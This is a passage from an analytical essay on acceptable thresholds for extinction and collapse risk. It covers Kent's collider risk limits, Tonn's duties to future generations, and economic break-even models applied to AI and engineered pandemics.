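Kent needs two principles from standard risk analysis to compare this gamble to 120 certain deaths. One is that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad for society as one death. The other is that people dislike risk, so a gamble on a terrible loss is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent was sure that RHIC would never have got political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number at ten or fewer.

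Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A better reply would have been that societies accept certain deaths for a large enough benefit, as Britain did with the 38 or so that its gas supplies caused each year. But gas heats millions of homes, and the laboratories had called the collider's risk negligible, rather than justified by its benefits. Kent's argument succeeds against that claim. He reckons that a risk of killing 6 billion people is negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one, which means a probability far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

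For a stricter standard, Kent turned to Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. Its rules for burying solid nuclear waste capped the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at 1 in 100,000 a year, and required operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 1 in a million. Kent took an accident that kills about five people as typical. A yearly risk of 1 in a million then gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and the probability of killing 6 billion people that gives the same number is

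$$p = \frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-16} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ a year}$$

Kent concluded that an acceptable bound should be far below 10⁻¹⁵, since people are averse to large disasters. On an F-N chart, this calculation is a line with a slope of 1 that starts at five deaths. It is about 2,000 times stricter than HSE's industrial criterion extended with the same slope, and the entire difference comes from its stricter starting rule.

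The starting point is open to challenge. One in a million is the level at which the board no longer required operators to reduce the risk, and its cap was ten times higher. The most exposed group could also number a few hundred people instead of five. With the higher cap and a group of 500, the same calculation gives about 10⁻¹², close to the figure from HSE's criterion. The board also wrote its rule to protect each member of the group, whatever the group's size. Someone who read it purely as a limit on individual risk could argue that it permits a 1 in a million chance of extinction every year. The rule does not require Kent's reading, though his is more sensible for the same reasons that it is dangerous to apply individual limits to extinction.

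### Adding the people not yet born

Kent then counted future generations. He supposed that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth remains habitable, about a billion years, with a population of about 10 billion, lives of 100 years and a quality of life at least as good as today's. He left out any settlement of other planets, which would raise the total. The number of lives at stake is then

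$$10^{10} \times \frac{10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{17}$$

That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent gave future lives the same weight as present ones because he saw no good reason to prefer a stranger alive now to a stranger born later. The radiation board also required that people at any future date be protected at least as well as people are now.

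He called the calculation crude. Its weakest input is the length of the future, and changing that alone shifts the limit considerably. The table applies his allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year to futures of different lengths.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alive in 2003 | 6 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The next 10,000 years | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| The next million years | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
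| The next billion years | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

The expected length of the future also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If the yearly risk of extinction from all other causes stays constant at $r$, humanity can expect to last about $1/r$ years. If the 0.18% a year implied by Toby Ord's estimate were all extinction risk and never fell, the expected future would be only 550 years and would contain about 55 billion lives, so Kent's method would allow a new risk of about 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The 10⁻²² limit is justified only if the total risk soon drops to about one in a billion a year and stays there. Oddly, the method therefore sets a looser limit on new risks when existing risks are higher.

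### Kent's replies to his critics

Some physicists objected that Kent had counted the harm the experiment risked but ignored its benefits. He partly agreed. He replied that the test of 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, since people who reject that trade know what the collider is for. But he conceded that a discovery at RHIC might one day save a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. This concession weakens his argument more than he allowed. If a collider had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to something that saved humanity, that would outweigh a 10⁻¹⁵ risk of destroying it a thousand times over. But it could equally lead to a new weapon. At such small probabilities nobody can tell whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, which is one reason some people prefer to ignore very small probabilities.

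Another objection was that such limits would halt science. Kent replied that regulators already use limits of 1 in a million, and that nobody had shown that particular catastrophes couldn't be made many times less likely than that. He thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments at Brookhaven would almost certainly have lowered the bounds, but they were far above his limits. The strongest bound in the revised review is 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, which is 2,000 times Kent's looser limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and the most cautious bound is a billion times that limit. The collider could have met even the looser limit only by relying on the theoretical arguments, which Kent chose not to quantify.

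He also considered the objection that humanity need not minimise its risk of death, because individuals don't. He replied that saving lives is the value people agree on most widely. The comparison is also difficult because a laboratory would be risking everyone's life, not just its own as a mountaineer does.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had meanwhile discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put the chance of a collision with an asteroid 10 kilometres across at about 10⁻⁸ a year, and the chance that one wipes out humanity at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The CERN group's main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, falls inside that range. Kent reported that many thoughtful people found some version of the test reasonable and many equally thoughtful people found it entirely irrational. He sided with the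 second group. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, so it hardly changes the total. People can also look for asteroids and may be able to deflect them, so the natural risk is not strictly unavoidable.

### Does it matter if nobody is left?

The step from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² depends on the moral premise that future lives count. To test whether someone holds it, Kent asked whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet remained habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must care about what comes afterwards. Kent didn't know which answer most people would give, but thought policy should follow the majority view.

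In *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, Kellis and Torres (2025) distinguish "equivalence" views from "further-loss" views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those who go through it, and a disaster that spares a few is about as bad. On a further-loss view, the end of humanity is an additional loss. Someone with an equivalence view can accept Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ and reject his 10⁻²².

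Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to any principle that permitted it. She considers four possible reasons against extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two. People who never exist cannot object, so 10¹⁷ missing lives would not tighten the limit. Many contractualists also refuse to add up different people's complaints, which would undermine Kent's first step too. Each person could then complain only about their own risk of death, and the natural threshold would be a limit on individual risk, such as HSE's 1 in a million a year.

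People who discount unborn lives can still think extinction is bad. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, describes philosophers who think that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, but that it would still be bad for humanity to end. Some of them point to things people value now and want to last, others to projects that extinction would cut short. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people regard extinction as a catastrophic tragedy but agree less about why. The reason matters for a threshold because counting lives produces a number directly, while valuing science or culture does not.

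### Tonn's three duties

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) estimates the acceptable risk from three duties: fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All of its estimates are at or below 10⁻²⁰.

Fairness, in its simplest form, means giving later generations at least as much protection as the present one gives itself, as the radiation board required. The idea of unfinished business goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if humanity ended before completing its long-term endeavours. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, describe the duty to maintain options as leaving future generations free to explore "their own paths through time and space". They also list duties to prevent extinction, to pass on sustainable societies and to protect what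 is essential to being human.

None of these duties gives a numerical threshold. Calculating one requires specifying how many people the duty protects, for how long and with what certainty. Some simple illustrations, which are not Tonn's own calculations, show how much these quantities have to contribute to reach 10⁻²⁰.

Fairness to each individual would require a limit no stricter than 1 in a million a year, if that is the protection people have now. One could reach 10⁻²⁰ by allowing a 1 in a million risk of a single death and dividing it by 10¹⁴, the number of people who would live over a million years at a population of 10 billion. Nearly all the strictness comes from the number of lives, as it does in Kent's calculation. Knutzen argues that justice and fairness are reasons to treat people well if humanity continues, but not reasons for it to continue. A duty of fairness would still protect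 the last generation from a violent death, but it is less clear that it would protect anyone from never being born.

The argument from unfinished business depends on the chance of surviving long enough to finish. Knutzen's main example is science. If science needed another million years, a 99% chance of completing it would require an extinction risk below about 10⁻⁸ a year. For a billion years, the limit would be about 10⁻¹¹. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ a year would give a 99% chance of surviving for 10¹⁸ years, roughly 70 million times the age of the universe, and it is hard to think of any business that would take so long. Bennett regarded his attitude as a personal preference, not as a principle that ought to convince others, so it is a weak basis for a limit that would bind everyone.

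The duty to maintain options could work like the limit for aircraft systems, where regulators divided an overall allowance among the possible failures. Suppose all generations over the next billion years are together allowed a 1 in a million risk of closing off every option for their successors. Divided equally, that allows a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per year. A yearly limit of 10⁻²⁰ would require an overall allowance 100,000 times smaller.

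The duties can support limits anywhere from 1 in a million to 10⁻²⁰ or lower, depending on the assumptions added to them. Three duties all lead to figures at or below 10⁻²⁰, but this agreement is weak confirmation if each calculation uses the same enormous numbers of future people or years.

Tonn later turned to what a society should do when a risk is above the limit. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) set out six levels of action, from doing nothing at Level I to an extreme war footing at Level VI, with whole economies organised around reducing the risk of extinction. They describe the risk over the next 1,000 years by a lower and an upper probability instead of a single estimate, and combine various patterns of these probabilities with three perspectives on duty: fairness, maintaining options and "no regrets". The scheme resembles the asteroid rules more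 than a licensing limit, since a higher risk calls for a stronger response. But a threshold of 10⁻²⁰ would help little in choosing between the levels. Kent's asteroid estimate alone gives a risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 years, so both the lower and the upper probability would always be far above the limit. Choosing a level would require other thresholds, closer to the range of probabilities over which people disagree.

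### Natural extinction and inherited risks

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how large the natural risk could be, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting so long would have been

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{14{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

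or less than one in a million, so they conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance of surviving would have been about 10%, and they call a risk below that level likely. The longer record of the genus *Homo* brings the likely bound down to 1 in 870,000 a year.

The evidence on particular hazards suggests that the true rate is much lower than these bounds, but still above Kent's and Tonn's limits. *Extinction of the human species* reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could kill everyone, and that some scholars think groups of people would survive an impact like the one 66 million years ago. If such an impact had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, then at 10⁻⁸ impacts a year the extinction risk would be 10⁻¹¹ a year. That is 10,000 times Kent's limit for present lives and a hundred billion times his limit with future lives included.

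*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a companion to Tonn's work on human extinction, nevertheless argues that humanity already meets the ethical standard for extinction risk, though "by chance, not by design". If that standard is anywhere near 10⁻²⁰, the claim is false, because the extinction risk from asteroids alone is higher.

So neither limit was ever attainable as a cap on the total risk of extinction. They make more sense as limits on risks that someone chooses to create. A laboratory can decline to run a physics experiment, and the public can object to being endangered by it. Nobody imposed the asteroid risk, and people can only decide how much to spend on reducing it. In ordinary morality, endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them, so the limit for an imposed risk can reasonably be much stricter than for a natural one.

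However, this defence is hard to reconcile with the reasoning that produced 10⁻²², which counts lives equally whether a collider or an asteroid ends them. If 10¹⁷ future lives count in full, an asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ a year means an expected loss of 100 million lives every year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die annually from all causes. Governments would then have to put asteroid defence ahead of medicine, and something like Tonn and Stiefel's war footing would already be justified. Someone who finds this absurd can give future lives less weight, but that also loosens the limit on colliders. Or they can base the limit on a duty not to impose risks, but then they need another reason for choosing 10⁻²² over 10⁻¹⁵ or 1 in a million.

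### From extinction to collapse

Kent and Tonn wrote about extinction. To get a limit for collapse from the same kind of count, one compares what each event would cost. Let $N$ be the number of people alive, $F$ the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, $D$ the number who would die in the collapse, and $q$ the chance that humanity never recovers from it. If a permanent collapse loses nearly all of the future and a temporary one loses very little, the two limits are related by

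$$p_{\text{collapse}} = p_{\text{extinction}} \times \frac{N + F}{D + qF}$$

When $F$ is very large, present deaths hardly affect the result and the fraction is close to $1/q$. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, the limit for collapse is then about 100 times higher than the limit for extinction. If only present lives count, $F$ is zero and the fraction is $N/D$, so it depends only on the death toll. The table starts from Kent's two limits and assumes a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity.

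| Lives counted | Limit for extinction | Limit for collapse, 1 in 100 permanent | Limit for collapse, 1 in 2 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Present and 10¹⁷ future | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The assumption about permanent collapse is common. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a catastrophe that ruins the environment and permanently reduces people to foraging. He grouped it with extinction because it would destroy almost all of humanity's potential. The arithmetic supports him if the number of lives is what matters. Ten million foragers living 100 years each, for a billion years, would add up to 10¹⁴ lives, a thousandth of Kent's total. But anyone who thinks those lives would be worth living might hesitate to treat the foragers' world as nearly equivalent to an empty one.

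In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom calls disasters from which humanity could eventually recover "endurable", but adds that this does not make them acceptable. Their toll is very small in a count that includes the far future. A dark age of 1,000 years in which nobody lived would mean the loss of 10¹¹ lives, whereas a 1% chance of permanent collapse means an expected loss of 10¹⁵. Stores of seeds and tools that cut the chance that a collapse would be permanent from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would therefore raise the acceptable probability of collapse tenfold, even if they saved nobody during the collapse. The deaths of 800 million people would equal the expected loss of future lives only if the chance of never recovering were about 1 in 120 million.

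## What risk of catastrophe would a cost-benefit test accept?

Adrian Kent conceded that a discovery at a collider might one day save many lives, but his numerical limits did not account for such benefits. Economists include them by estimating people's welfare with and without a risky technology. They then find the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which the technology's expected benefits equal its expected losses.

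Let $W_0$ be total welfare, now and in the future, without the technology, and $W_A$ total welfare if the technology succeeds. If failure means extinction, and welfare after extinction is zero, a technology with a probability $p$ of failure has an expected welfare of $(1-p)W_A$. Setting this equal to $W_0$ gives

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

A technology that would raise total welfare by a quarter has a break-even risk of extinction of 20%, and one that would double it has a break-even risk of 50%. A collapse leaves survivors, so some welfare $W_C$ remains and the break-even risk becomes $(W_A - W_0)/(W_A - W_C)$. If success would raise welfare from 100 to 105, the break-even risk is 4.8% for extinction but 20% for a collapse that would lower welfare to 80.

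These limits apply to a single gamble, unlike the yearly limits for nuclear sites. The formula also treats each danger separately, though one catastrophe can make another more likely.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this test to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in final form in 2024. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare and must decide once whether to adopt an AI that would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but might immediately kill everyone.

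The answer depends on the discount rate and relative risk aversion, which economists also use in many other calculations. The discount rate is the percentage by which welfare counts for less with each year of delay. At 3%, welfare a century from now counts for about 5% as much as welfare today. Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a value of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Economists call a value of 1 log utility because welfare then rises with the logarithm of consumption. Welfare has no upper limit in that case, but at values above 1 it does, however much people consume.

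The planner also needs to know how good life is compared with death. In American estimates, the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

The case with a risk aversion of 2 is easy to work by hand. If $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's average, welfare per year is $7 - 1/c$, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The discount rate, after allowing for births and deaths, is 2%. Total welfare is then

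$$W_0 = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + 0.02} = 325$$

$$W_A = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + 0.10} \approx 341.7$$

Multiplying the growth rate by five raises total welfare by only about 5%, and the break-even risk is 4.9%. The table lists this cut-off and Jones's others.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
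| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption barely changes the limit, because it would raise yearly welfare only from 6 to 7. At a risk aversion of 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and many economists prefer values above 1.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. The third column assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does, so they offset the risk of death directly. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling that lifespan doubles the population and, without discounting, total welfare, so the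 planner would accept a 50% chance of extinction. This result depends on counting a year added to an existing life as worth the same as a year lived by someone who would otherwise never exist. Anyone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake would accept less risk.

Jones also considers a planner who can choose how long to run the AI, which adds 10% to consumption each year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life equals the growth rate, which happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With log utility, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should never start, because a year of life is initially worth six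 years' consumption, and 2% times 6 is 12%, more than the 10% gain. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, but they show that a small error in a risk estimate could change the decision from 40 years of use to none.

### From 45% to 0.0011%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and government. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30%. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, their table gives a break-even risk of extinction of about 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.0011% at 2. One passage misprints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table, the formula and a later passage all give 0.28%.

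The first case has a simple formula. With log utility, consumption that starts at $C_0$ and grows at a rate $g$ gives total welfare of

$$W = \frac{\ln C_0}{\rho} + \frac{g}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The first term is the value of living at today's standard for ever, and the second is the value of growth. A figure of about 10.76 for $\ln C_0$ reproduces the table:

$$W_0 = \frac{10.76}{0.03} + \frac{0.0175}{0.03^2} \approx 378$$

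$$W_A = \frac{10.76}{0.03} + \frac{0.30}{0.03^2} \approx 692$$

The break-even risk is therefore $1 - 378/692$, or about 45%.

At a risk aversion of 1.5, welfare per year is $2(1 - 1/\sqrt{C})$, which can never exceed 2. It is already 1.99 at today's consumption, so growth can add at most about half a percent. A planner should therefore accept almost no risk of losing everything for the sake of growth. At a risk aversion of 2, people today already have 99.998% of the maximum welfare.

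That seems implausibly close to perfection. It results from where Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero, which they interpret as the minimum consumption for survival. If $\ln C_0$ is 10.76, people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If today's consumption were instead 100 times the minimum, the three break-even risks would be 64%, 6.2% and 0.54%.

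Their assumption also implies a very high value for a year of life. The last column of the table below keeps their growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years' consumption, which is Jones's figure.

| Relative risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
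| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0011% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the break-even risk about 40,000-fold in Growiec and Prettner's calculation, but only about eightfold with Jones's value of life. A limit on welfare favours caution, and Growiec and Prettner are right that most estimates of risk aversion are above 1. However, the smallest break-even risks depend on a value of life far above any estimate based on people's choices about dangerous jobs.

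The calculation also treats the world without AI as safe. Toby Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of roughly 7% this century from causes other than AI, or about 0.07% a year. If all of that were extinction risk and would last indefinitely unless a successful AI removed it, the break-even risk at 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 2.6%. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other dangers, for example by designing vaccines, but warn that it could also increase them by designing pathogens. They think the danger from AI itself is several orders of magnitude greater than any other risk it could remove.

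### Patience

With log utility, a more patient planner, who uses a lower discount rate, accepts a higher risk of extinction. As the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk rises from 45% to 88%. Immediate extinction destroys all welfare whatever the discount rate, but most of the benefits of growth come later, so a patient planner gives them more weight. In the formula, the growth term $g/\rho^2$ increases faster than the other term as $\rho$ falls.

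Growiec and Prettner state this as a general result, but it fails in their table at a risk aversion of 1.5, where lowering the discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to maximum utility, and AI only gets them there sooner. Without discounting, the entire gain from 30% growth would be worth about six months of life at today's standard. A lower discount rate also raises the value of the future that the planner risks for this gain.

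Discounting makes extinction more acceptable under this test the later it comes. At a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner who rejects a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction 196 years after the AI takes over, because the years after that make up only about 0.28% of discounted welfare. With log utility, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years. A regulator who used this test would need separate limits for immediate and delayed disasters, and the limits for delayed ones would be hard to defend to the people alive when the disaster happens.

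Growiec and Prettner also model the danger as growing with the economy until it reaches a permanent ceiling. In the same middle case, the planner would accept a ceiling of at most about 0.009% a year, or just under 0.9% a century. The annual figure is about nine times the upper line in Britain's draft nuclear principles for an accident that kills 100 or more people.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

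Break-even analysis can also be applied to a whole field of activity. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is worth the danger that small groups will learn to engineer deadly viruses sooner. In a simplified version, a parent knows that the period of danger from such viruses will begin when their child is born, and can pause science to delay it by one year.

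An extra year of danger adds a probability $d$ that the child dies. The grandchild would then never be born, so the expected loss is $2d$ lifetimes. But a pause would also deprive the grandchild of a year of scientific progress. Clancy estimates that this year would raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

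$$d^* = \frac{0.125\% + 0.261\%}{2} \approx 0.2\% \text{ a year}$$

A more detailed model gives 0.12%. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament that included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The forecasts imply an added risk of 0.002% to 0.04% a year, so the benefits of science exceed the expected deaths by a factor of at least three.

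The limit of 0.12% is high in human terms, equal to nearly 10 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The limit isn't very sensitive to the value placed on life, because most of the benefit is also longer life. Clancy values a healthy year at two years' income. Using Jones's figure of six years' income would lower the simple estimate only from 0.2% to 0.15%.

These calculations assume that humanity survives, so later generations keep benefiting from today's science. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, the break-even risk rises to about 0.26%. The possibility of extinction can reverse the conclusion. The specialists put the probability of extinction about 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. In one version of Clancy's model, the specialists' forecasts make faster science undesirable if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With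 the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but acknowledges there is little evidence about what the long-run future is worth.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below the break-even level may still be far too high if people can reduce it cheaply. With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to forgo AI. But the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. The break-even risk resembles the upper line in British safety regulation, below which the duty to make reasonable reductions still applies.

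In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate how much prevention ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting mainly from Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over the next decade. They propose a set of measures, including better detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety, that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

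American agencies compare such costs with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, for example, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley use this figure, the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range. They assume that the measures reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, its present value is

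$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on longtermism, which in its strong form holds that the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. The calculation also excludes the lives of people in other countries. An ALARP test that counts costs as grossly disproportionate only when they exceed 10 times the benefit would justify spending up to about $6.5 trillion for the same reduction.

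The estimate of effectiveness is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate it from the effects of individual measures. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. They think the true reduction is nearer 0.5 points, but that would mean eliminating more than a quarter of the risk.

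*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone, again counting only people alive today. In the paper's main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over about a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

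Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. By his approximate formula, no spending would be worthwhile in the main case if the initial risk were below about 0.3%. This threshold depends on how effective prevention is. The main case assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove only half of the avoidable risk, so a cheap and effective precaution would be worth taking at a much lower probability.

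### Can small personal risks put a price on extinction?

All these results rely on an estimate of the value of life, and the standard estimates come from small risks to individuals. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably not accept $10 million for certain death. People's wealth also limits what they can pay to avoid a risk. At $10 million per life, as Jones notes, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than yearly GDP per person, about $85,000. For a 10% risk the figure would be $1 million, which most people don't have. The amount they would demand to accept such a risk has no similar limit. A developer who had to buy everyone's consent might therefore face a much stricter threshold than one who only had to outbid what people could pay for safety.

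Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would regard extinction as worse. One reason, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that births can replace people who die separately, but extinction leaves nobody to have children.

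This objection supports a lower limit than the models give, but it doesn't establish a specific figure. Growiec and Prettner add that they use one measure of risk aversion to determine both how people prefer to spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody has shown that the two attitudes match.

The models are even less reliable for collapse. In Jones's example with a risk aversion of 2, yearly welfare is $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to the American average. Welfare falls to zero at a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. At a tenth it is −3, so the formula implies that a permanent collapse to that standard would be worse than extinction, and that many people alive today would be better off dead. Fitting the curve to Americans was reasonable for studying increases in wealth, but the curve doesn't describe poverty.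 The value assigned to very low consumption also matters in Martin Weitzman's argument that unlikely but extreme climate damage can dominate a cost-benefit calculation.

### Future people and present decision-makers

Leaving out future generations usually understates the case for prevention. When Jones adds a future population only as large as the present one, optimal spending on AI safety rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The effect on break-even risk depends on whether AI also lengthens lives. If risk aversion is above 1 and AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the break-even risk in Jones's earlier model falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk can exceed 90%, because the population grows faster and the planner counts all the additional people.

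Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think governments should avoid a policy that gives overwhelming weight to future lives, because it would impose extreme costs on present people for minute reductions in risk and voters would reject it. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the same reduction, partly because successive measures have less risk left to remove. Halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point, but halving it again removes only a quarter of a point. As a compromise, they would also count what citizens are willing to pay to help future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could start to rebuild. How well future generations are protected would then depend on the generosity of present voters, which may be politically realistic but doesn't answer the claim that future people have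 rights of their own.

The people who will decide also have different incentives from the imaginary planner. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few political leaders and company heads may choose for everyone, and that, judging by their careers, they seem unusually tolerant of existential risk. If their risk aversion is 1 and the public's is 1.5, they would accept a 45% risk and the public 0.28%. Poorer people would also accept more risk than richer people, because they have more to gain from growth. In Jones's example with a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk is 4.9% for someone with average American consumption and 10% for someone with half as much.

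Competition adds a further bias toward accepting risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both suffer if an AI caused a catastrophe. A planner acting for both would count both losses. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of one developer's loss, and ignore the cost of building the AI. The planner would then accept a risk of up to 4.8%, whereas a developer who counted only its own loss would accept up to 9.1%. The gap would be far wider if the planner also counted everyone else's losses.

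## What risk do people say they would accept, and who should decide?

The planner in an economic model accepts or rejects a risk on everyone's behalf, using a level of risk aversion that the economist has chosen. Other researchers have tried to find out how much risk the public will tolerate, first by studying the dangers people already live with and later by asking them.

### Risks that people already run

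In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for acceptable levels of risk in accident records. He assumed that society's past choices about technology reveal how it trades deaths against benefits, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists three patterns he reported. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

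The first two patterns, taken literally, would imply a limit on imposed risks. The average risk of death from all causes, mostly disease, is about 1 in 100 a year. If that is the ceiling for voluntary risks, the ceiling for imposed ones is a thousand times lower, about 1 in 100,000 a year.

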